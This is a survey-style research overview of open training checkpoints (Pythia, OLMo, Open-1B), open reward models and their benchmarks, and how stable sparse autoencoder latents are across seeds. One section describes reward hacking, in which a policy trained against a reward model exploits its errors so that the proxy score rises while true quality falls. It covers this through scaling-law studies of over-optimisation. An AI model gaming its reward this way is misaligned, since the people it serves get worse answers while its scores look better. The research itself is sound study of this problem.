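The third case study examined when models start to do better on questions about things that appear often in their training text. The team gave models trained on deduplicated data trivia questions and arithmetic problems such as "What is 23 times 7?" For each checkpoint, they counted how often the relevant names or numbers had appeared in the training text up to that point. *Pythia* reports that a correlation between frequency and accuracy appeared after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models mostly failed regardless of frequency.

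The paper's multiplication results look more gradual than the phase change it describes. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 12B model's accuracy gap between the most and least frequent tenths of numbers grew from 13 points at step 13,000 to 29 at step 39,000, 47 at step 65,000 and 76 by the end. The correlation between frequency and accuracy also doesn't establish that frequency is the cause, because some common numbers, such as 10, are easy to multiply.

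Kuditipudi and colleagues' test gave strong evidence that the 2.8B "deduplicated" model was trained on the standard Pile. If so, the team counted this model's terms in the wrong version of the Pile. Common numbers are probably common in both versions, so the error may not have changed the result much.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) first used controlled training to show that when some entities appear in text more often than others, models go through a phase of relying on frequency as a shortcut. It then looked for the same phases in OLMo 2, using 26 public checkpoints for each of four model sizes from 1B to 32B. The smaller models did not reliably learn even to compare countries by area, so the study used the 32B model for its wider set of comparisons.

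### Suites before and after Pythia

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published checkpoints two years before Pythia, in a project called Mistral (unrelated to the French company). Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five GPT-2 Small and five GPT-2 Medium models, each with a different random seed, and saved 610 checkpoints per run. This design is good for measuring how much chance affects training, but it covers only two model sizes, the larger with 355M parameters. Hosting all 22 terabytes of checkpoints was expensive, so the team at first put a small subset online and suggested mailing the rest on hard drives. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* now gives access to checkpoints through the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

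Pythia offered more model sizes but only one seed. EleutherAI later added nine seeds for each of five small sizes, a set called PolyPythias (van der Wal et al., 2025).

Later projects mostly trained models for longer or on a wider choice of data. LLM360 published checkpoints for two 7B models trained on very different text, Amber (mainly natural language) and Crystal (with much more code). The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 goes up to 32B parameters, and even its 1B model trained on 4 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Pythia. For Olmo 3, the institute published checkpoints from three successive stages of training, which *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used to follow a model through all three. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues varied the data more systematically in *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) by training small models on eight open datasets.

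| Release | Models | Checkpoints | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 2021 | GPT-2 Small and Medium | 610 per run | Five seeds at each size |
| Pythia, 2023 | 70M to 12B | 154 per run | Eight sizes; duplicates kept or removed |
| LLM360, from 2023 | Amber and Crystal, both 7B | 360 for Amber | Mostly natural language or more code |
| OLMo 2, from 2024 | 1B to 32B | Starting before step 1,000 | Four sizes, with much longer training |
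| open-sci-ref, 2025 | 0.13B to 1.7B | At intermediate steps | Eight datasets |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 7B and 32B | From three stages | Stages of training |

Pythia remains useful alongside the newer suites. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's output layer develops, used Pythia as its main family and OLMo 2 as a check. It excluded Olmo 3 because its first stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, TinyLlama because its first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3 because its checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart.

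Pythia's published checkpoints can be too far apart to study brief changes during training. The model page *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026) describes a new 10,000-step run made to study a period in which the model does worse than chance at working out who receives something in a sentence. With a checkpoint every 50 steps during this period, the researchers placed the low point at step 2,850. The published suite has no checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 3,000. But the new run used a different seed, so the original model's low point may be at a different step.

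### The order in which models learn

Public checkpoints are most valuable for comparing models that no academic group could afford to train. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models acquire skills in the same order. They used nine models from Pythia, LLM360, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, ranging from 410M to 13B parameters, and took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training.

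The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in upper case or turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combine several steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, they found the first checkpoint at which accuracy on each task passed a fixed threshold, and ranked the tasks by how early this happened. The correlation between different models' rankings averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, and learned multistep arithmetic late. They usually learned combined tasks after the simple tasks that made them up.

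There are two reasons to be cautious about this agreement. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues defined emergence relative to each model's own best score instead of a fixed threshold. They also grouped all the tasks a model never learned at the end of its ranking, which may have raised the agreement between models that failed at the same tasks, even if they learned the other tasks in different orders.

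Other work suggests that the last checkpoint can give a misleading picture of a training run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on prompts whose examples had reversed labels, so that a model had to follow the examples instead of its memorised associations. During training, models switched back and forth between following the examples and relying on memory. On the study's tests, an Olmo 3 32B checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than one from 4.9 trillion. If only the later weights had been public, researchers could have underestimated how well the model had generalised shortly before.

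### Small models and single runs

Pythia's models are now too weak for many questions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how models pick the right label from examples in a prompt. OLMo 2 7B could do the hardest version of the task by 630 billion tokens of training, more than twice the length of Pythia's run. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so those checkpoints could not show the order in which the parts of the ability develop.

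Most suites also have only one run per configuration. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined five small Pythia runs and found that the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared in all of them at about 2.1 billion tokens. The paper attributes the shared timing to their common training settings, and notes that a single run of each can't show how timing varies with the seed. The spacing of the checkpoints may also contribute. Pythia's checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens is step 1,000 and the previous one is step 512, so the runs could have differed by hundreds of steps without anyone seeing it.

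### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Pythia was released with its training data, the order of that data, its code and its settings, yet outsiders who rerun the training do not get the same weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trace this to how computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training involves huge numbers of such sums, and different chips, or different numbers of chips, add them in different orders.

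*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated report on a personal website, shows how fast a rerun can drift from the published checkpoints. It restarted the deduplicated 70M model from the published step-0 weights, with the right data but fewer GPUs than EleutherAI had used. The cosine similarity between the new and published weights was 1 to six decimal places at step 2, 0.990 at step 512, and 0.933 at step 1,000 of 143,000. Training on the wrong version of the Pile gave 0.922 at step 1,000, so most of the drift did not come from the choice of data.

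The reruns tested the suspicion that the "deduplicated" 2.8B model was actually trained on the standard Pile. Reruns on the standard Pile consistently came slightly closer to the published "deduplicated" checkpoints than reruns on the deduplicated Pile did, which agrees with Kuditipudi and colleagues. The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence".

Drift also matters for restart experiments. A group that repeats the pronoun study on its own machines should finish the run once with the altered text and once with the original. If it compares its altered model only with EleutherAI's final weights, it can't separate the effect of the pronouns from that of the hardware.

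Donaghy and colleagues removed the drift by forcing every sum into a fixed order, which made training somewhat slower. Their model, Open-1B, has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens. They published a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can load one, replay a step on a single ordinary GPU or an Apple computer, and get exactly the same bits as the original cluster of 48 GPUs. A single machine would take too long to replay the whole run, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If Pythia-2.8B had been released this way, replaying a step could have settled which text went into it.

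Open-1B can't replace a suite because it comes in only one size, with one seed. It also scores lower than OLMo 2 1B on a set of ten benchmarks (50.1 against 61.5), though it was trained on a tenth of the tokens.

### What is still available

Pythia's weights remain easy to get. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists all 154 checkpoints and shows more than 526,000 downloads in a month. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* page offers the models trained with extra seeds, with files recording their data order. However, the rerun report found that files for the standard 2.8B model held the wrong weights, and EleutherAI was repairing them.

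The site that first distributed the Pile, Pythia's training text, withdrew it after copyright complaints, chiefly about Books3, a component made up of pirated books. The Pythia-70M model card still directs readers to the Pile's official website or a community mirror. EleutherAI's 2025 instructions instead link to tokenised, pre-shuffled copies on Hugging Face, which are more useful for repeating a run because they preserve the order of the training data. The team that retrained Pythia-160M in 2026 was still able to stream the deduplicated Pile.

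These copies contain the same books in another form, so the same complaints could presumably get them removed too. Researchers could then still use the checkpoints to see when an ability appears, but those without a copy of the text could not match a checkpoint with its data or repeat the pronoun experiment. Newer projects have tried to reduce this risk. Donaghy and colleagues built Open-1B's training set from four public collections that they describe as permissively licensed, and published the whole set with the model.

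## What do open reward models provide as common reference points for RLHF research?

A published reward model gives RLHF researchers a common target for new training runs. If two groups each train a private reward model, they are optimizing for different scores, even if both call the score "reward".

Suppose one group reports that its method raised the average reward by 2 points, and another reports a rise of 4. The second method may be better, or the second group's reward model may spread its scores more widely, favour a different kind of answer, or be easier to exploit. Readers can't check for these differences without the reward models' weights.

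These differences can be large. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score the same one-token answers to the same question. The average score ranged from about −30 for one model to 17 for another. Rescaling can remove that difference, but not differences in how the models rank the answers. When the ten models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, the rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.55, which means that two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order on average.

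Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how the choice of reward model can affect a training result. They trained two language models with four open reward models from their own company, Skywork AI, and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned on example answers only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
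| First Skywork series, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First Skywork series, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

If two groups had trained Llama with the best and worst of these reward models and kept the reward models private, a reader could easily have credited the 9-point gap to the groups' training methods. If both groups had used the same reward model, they could have compared their methods directly. Researchers also use open reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers, to label new preference data, and to replace human judges in experiments that need far more ratings than people could give.

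### From OpenAssistant to Skywork-Reward-V2

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, released an early open reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) still cites it and gives the exact file revision so that readers can find the same weights. AlpacaFarm, a Stanford project for simulating RLHF cheaply, released another, which has 7 billion parameters.

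Many more open reward models followed after March 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench. The institute called it the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a starting model or had very similar training data, so agreement between two of them about an answer is weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed models.

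Skywork AI released its first series of reward models in 2024, along with its 80,000 preference pairs, and later corrected the series. The second series, Skywork-Reward-V2, followed in July 2025. Its eight models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are built on Llama and Qwen3 models, and were trained on 26 million pairs.

The team gathered the pairs from more than 40 public sources and cleaned them in two stages. In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked pairs by hand, using search engines and language models. The team trained a reward model, found the hand-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs among the unchecked data. A group of language models then labelled these similar pairs, with hand-checked examples in the prompt. The team repeated this process for eight rounds, which produced about a million pairs.

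The second stage needed no further human work. The team trained a "gold" reward model on only the hand-checked pairs, then used it with the best reward model from the first stage to filter tens of millions more pairs. Adding 12 million pairs without such curation brought almost no improvement.

Annotators labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. People who download the models don't have to repeat that work or the training run.

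Across seven benchmarks, Skywork AI's main 8B model averaged 85.8, against 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, a 70B model. The 1.7B model also scored higher than that model, averaging 75.2. Skywork AI also released an experimental 8B version that averaged 88.6. Its training data included additional pairs that the filter had rejected, with their labels reversed.

Newer reward models are often generative, meaning they write out a judgement instead of returning only a number. Late-2026 papers such as *E-GenRM*, on shopping assistants, and *F²DR*, on research assistants, cite Skywork-Reward-V2 alongside the generative models RM-R1 and ReflectRM. The strongest open reward model of 2026 is hard to identify because the available scores often cover different tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues could report RM-R1's results on only three of their seven benchmarks, and the Skywork 8B model did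 better on all three.

Developers also have alternatives to reward models of this kind. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists programs that check answers and language model judges that follow a written rubric. It still uses a preference-trained reward model for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the answer.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

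*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer. In some pairs, the rejected answer had a small but verifiable fault, such as a bug or a factual error. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. By 2025, the leading models scored above 90%.

*RewardBench 2*, from the same institute, made the test harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model has already trained on them. For most items, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 25%. Five parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth, "ties", has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour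 of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

Models scored about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. A Stanford database now lists *RewardBench 2* results for 188 models and still does not list the benchmark as saturated.

### Does a good benchmark score predict a useful reward model?

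*RewardBench 2* first tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it ranks answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, without any change to the language model's weights. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and other skills, and 113 reward models chose among them. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose. Downloading a high-scoring model is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who needs a ranker.

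Training was less predictable. The team ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with 17 reward models. A penalty in PPO keeps the policy, the language model being trained, close to where it started. The policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

A very low RewardBench 2 score usually meant a poor training result, but the benchmark could not separate decent reward models from good ones. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, whose own scores were close to the 60.3 of a policy trained directly on preference pairs without a reward model.

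In *RewardBench 2*'s PPO experiments, results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different model from the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even though Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The paper therefore advises developers to "take the recipe" of a leading reward model and train their own version instead of using the published checkpoint.

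The Skywork results in the table cast doubt on a strict rule about shared lineage. The Llama-based 8B reward model was the best of the four for training Qwen2.5-7B, and the trained model slightly outscored Qwen's official chat version (52.3 against 51.2). This reward model had far more training data than those in the PPO experiment, which may have made it less sensitive to the mismatch. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical reward models built on different model families, so their runs can't measure the effect of lineage.

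*RewardBench 2* also found that reward models slightly favor answers written by their own base model or its relatives. If researchers use a single Llama-based reward model to compare several language models, it may give Llama models a small advantage, and everyone who adopts that reward model will repeat the error.

### Labelling preference data

Researchers can use an open reward model to turn pairs of answers into training data by marking the higher-scoring answer as chosen. They can also use it to check existing labels, keeping those that match its scores and reversing the others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several reward models on this second task by asking people whether each decision to keep or reverse a label was right.

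People agreed with 69% of the labels that the 8B model from the first Skywork series kept and 57% of those it reversed. Combining that model with the 27B model raised these figures only to 71% and 60%. The two reward models from the new pipeline, used together, reached 86% and 92%.

An older open model's accuracy was therefore close to chance when it contradicted an existing label. Such errors can spread widely, because one reward model's mistaken preferences become training data for others, whose users may not know where the labels came from.

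### Standing in for human judgement

A language model trained for long enough against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The score from the reward model then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and studying it requires measuring the true quality of more answers than people could rate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model. At first both scores rose, but with enough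 optimisation the gold score fell.

OpenAI did not publish the gold model, so outsiders could copy the design but not score outputs with the same model. Open reward models solved that problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used AlpacaFarm's 7B reward model as its gold standard, as an earlier study had done. It also started some of its proxy reward models from a fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint that the earlier study had published.

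Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a larger open model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They measured optimisation by $K$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the trained model's choice of answers moves away from the original model's. For best-of-N sampling, researchers conventionally use

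$$K = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

so choosing the best of 16 answers gives $K \approx 1.8$.

In their simplified model, the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, of which a share $p$ is relevant to a new prompt. The trainer knows nothing about the quality of the rest. The best of $n$ such draws beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ in expectation, and a limit on $K$ restricts the choice in a similar way. Together these give an upper bound on the true gain $\Delta$:

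$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Extra data therefore has diminishing returns. With $p = 1$ and enough optimisation, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raises the bound by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. If $K$ grows well beyond the logarithmic term, further optimisation can't bring more true improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

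Aouad and colleagues used the Nemotron model as the gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxy models of three sizes on those labels. They used the proxies to select from as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The gold model had to score more than a million test answers, which would have been impractical with human raters.

The highest gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, though, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variance compared with 99.2% for $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The experiment is good evidence against growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ specifically.

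Experiments like this compare one reward model with another, but people may judge the same answers differently. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) therefore describes its gold model as a "learned anchor", not an independent measure of writing quality. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. Because their gold model is public, others can at least repeat the study with it and check whether the curve changes with a different gold model.

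### Are the benchmark scores still informative?

Skywork-Reward-V2's large lead made some people suspicious. Zhilin Wang, who co-authored the competing preference dataset HelpSteer2, argued in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) that the results looked too good to be true. The prompts and correct answers for most of the benchmarks are public, so the training pairs could have included them. Nobody outside Skywork AI could check, because the company had not published its 26 million pairs.

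Wang found an indirect test in one part of the benchmark JudgeBench, where every prompt ends by asking the model to repeat its chosen letter five times, such as "KKKKK". The repetition has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct, so Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters and rescored the 154 items. Four Skywork reward models lost 5 to 6 percentage points. The experimental 8B version lost 13.6 points (21 items), falling from 80.5% to 66.9%, below the main 8B model's 70.1%.

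This is good evidence that the experimental version had learned something about the format of the test. It may have been trained on the benchmark's items or picked up a misleading pattern from the millions of reversed pairs, but researchers would need the training data to tell which.

The case against the main 8B model is weaker, since it lost only 4.6 points, the least of the five. It scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, against 76.7 for the best earlier reward model on that benchmark's own list. RewardBench 2 came out a month before the Skywork models, so there was little time for its items to leak into their training data. Wang also complained that the paper didn't test the models in RLHF. A later version added the training runs in the table above and a comparison with human judgements, in which the main 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. Outsiders can't repeat the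 human comparison because it used a private test set.

Wang's broader concern is that a developer who publishes everything invites others to look for contamination, while one who publishes only the weights can top the leaderboard with little risk that anyone will find it. Wang suggests labelling models on leaderboards by how much their makers have released, and keeping the data for some benchmarks private. Liu, Zeng and colleagues share part of this scepticism. They found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on other benchmarks.

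### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues used reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the highest scores went to versions of "love" in the one built on Gemma and versions of "freedom" in the one built on Llama.

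The researchers also compared the ten models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things and concepts. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they also saw pictures. The researchers suspect that training against harmful content taught the models to give lower scores to any mention of certain groups. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to avoid mentioning those groups even when it would be appropriate.

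This first study gave only weak evidence that the base model was responsible, because the base model's effect was no longer significant at the 5% level once the analysis included the models' RewardBench ranks.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested reward models using 54 versions of one question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (such as success and freedom) and "communion" (such as love and friendship). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

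They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With about 100,000 preference pairs it largely disappeared, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both with that much data. Two published reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

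More data may therefore reduce the problem without reliably removing it. The ten published models in these studies all predate Skywork-Reward-V2, so the results don't show whether 26 million pairs are enough. One-word answers are also unlike normal use, although in the first study a search for high-scoring longer answers found similar patterns.

The researchers could find these biases because the reward models' weights were public. A private reward model can have the same biases without outsiders noticing. The researchers also published the reward models from their own training runs so that others can repeat the analysis.

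### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Changing the random seed, like changing the base model, can produce a different reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

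The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For the largest size, accuracy at judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. They disagreed more when a language model was trained against one of them, because training produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from.

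A higher score from one open reward model is limited evidence that a method works, because the gain may partly reflect quirks of that model's training. A second reward model can check the result, but one from the same pretraining run is a poor choice. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models also overrated the answers the first model preferred. An independent check is harder to find because the top models on RewardBench resemble one another.

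Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the scores of five reward models made them harder to exploit, and that this worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They published their pretrained models, so others can build such an ensemble without repeating the pretraining, which is the most expensive step.

Even in the best groups, the reward models shared some errors. Summarisers trained to be factual wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. Averaging the reward models' scores could not remove these habits because every model in the group rewarded them.

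## Does a finding on one published artifact hold when the training is repeated?

Researchers who retrained SAEs with different random seeds found that many latents did not reappear. Groups that download the same published SAE can all find the same latent and agree about what it does, but they are examining the same weights, so their agreement is no evidence that the latent would appear in a newly trained SAE.

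### Two SAEs that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP sublayer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order; only their random starting weights differed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

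The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. A user who downloads one of them gets about 19,000 latents with no counterpart in the other, and can't tell from the file which ones they are. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the shared fraction was about 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in all. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents (roughly 11,500) still appeared in none of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

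Many of the unmatched latents look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A paper about the first latent could be correct about that SAE, but a group that trained the second SAE and looked for the same latent would not have found it.

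Latents that recurred in more SAEs tended to have better descriptions, so the chance of recurring is probably above 42% for the latents that researchers choose to write about. Overlap between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. The older ReLU SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on the sum of activations, overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations, but that nobody should treat it as a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

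### What recurs when single latents do not

A latent can fail to reappear because the new SAE missed that part of the activation space, or because it divided that part into different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

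About 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% reappeared in some runs but not others. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose. Possible causes of the gap are a different language model, half as many latents, and a test that ignored the encoder.

The unstable latents also had less effect. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable latents being active on fewer tokens (0.18% against 0.44%). Switching off the stable latents did much more damage than switching off the unstable ones, which barely affected the reconstruction and made GPT-2's predictions only modestly worse. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions,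 compared with 11% for stable latents.

Their explanation for the instability is geometric. If a language model uses many directions that lie in one plane, an SAE can place its latents in that plane in many ways that reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the seed determines which arrangement it reaches. Two SAEs can then cover the same plane while sharing hardly any latents in it. The group tested this on artificial data with 80 unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 nearly every time, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared in about a quarter of runs.

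In the GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable latents did occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main dimensions from one run described those in other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent arises in this way. If the explanation is broadly right, a claim about the region that a group of latents covers may survive retraining even when a claim about a single latent doesn't.

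The finding that unstable latents matter little is based on an average over ordinary text. A safety researcher might need a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour, and that latent would also contribute little to average reconstruction.

More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. SAE design made a larger difference in these results from Gerasimov and colleagues, which compare SAEs of similar sparsity.

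| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several sparsity levels at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU, the design used in both Gemma Scope suites, lost little accuracy here and had far fewer unstable latents than TopK. But these SAEs were small, and most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on much larger language models, so the percentages may not hold for Gemma Scope.

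### Should SAE research put consistency first?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat agreement between training runs as a main test of an SAE, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If latents don't recur, somebody has to repeat the laborious work of interpreting them for every new SAE. Consistency matters even more when a group trains on private text. Outsiders can't inspect the data, so recurrence across seeds is one of the few signs that a latent reflects the data rather than an accident of one run. Song and colleagues add that people who steer models with latents, or build circuits from them, already assume the latents are well defined.

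They propose a score that pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the similarity of their decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\cos(a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

Here $M$ is the number of latents and $\pi$ is a possible pairing. A score of 1 means both SAEs learned the same directions, up to sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80. Song and colleagues cite this as evidence that Paulo and Belrose are too pessimistic.

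The two results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues reported an average, which includes partial matches, while Paulo and Belrose counted only pairs with similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Even then, similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest group of latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

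Some researchers reply that an SAE can be useful for exploration even if its latents don't recur when training is repeated. Song and colleagues accept this for early exploration but want any claim about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability, which seems reasonable.

Consistency is harder to justify as a goal in itself, because a more consistent SAE isn't necessarily more accurate. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, the SAE had twice as many latents as there were true directions. It matched the true directions closely (0.95), but separate runs agreed less with each other (0.77), since several different latents could represent the same direction. The ReLU design in the table has the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. SAEs can also resemble each other because they started from the same weights, which may be true of Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all share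 one seed. Reporting a consistency score makes sense, but maximising it could produce a worse SAE.

Most users have only one SAE and can't compute such a score. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict from a single SAE which latents would recur. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds and calculated six statistics for each latent, such as how often it is active. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the group had expected.

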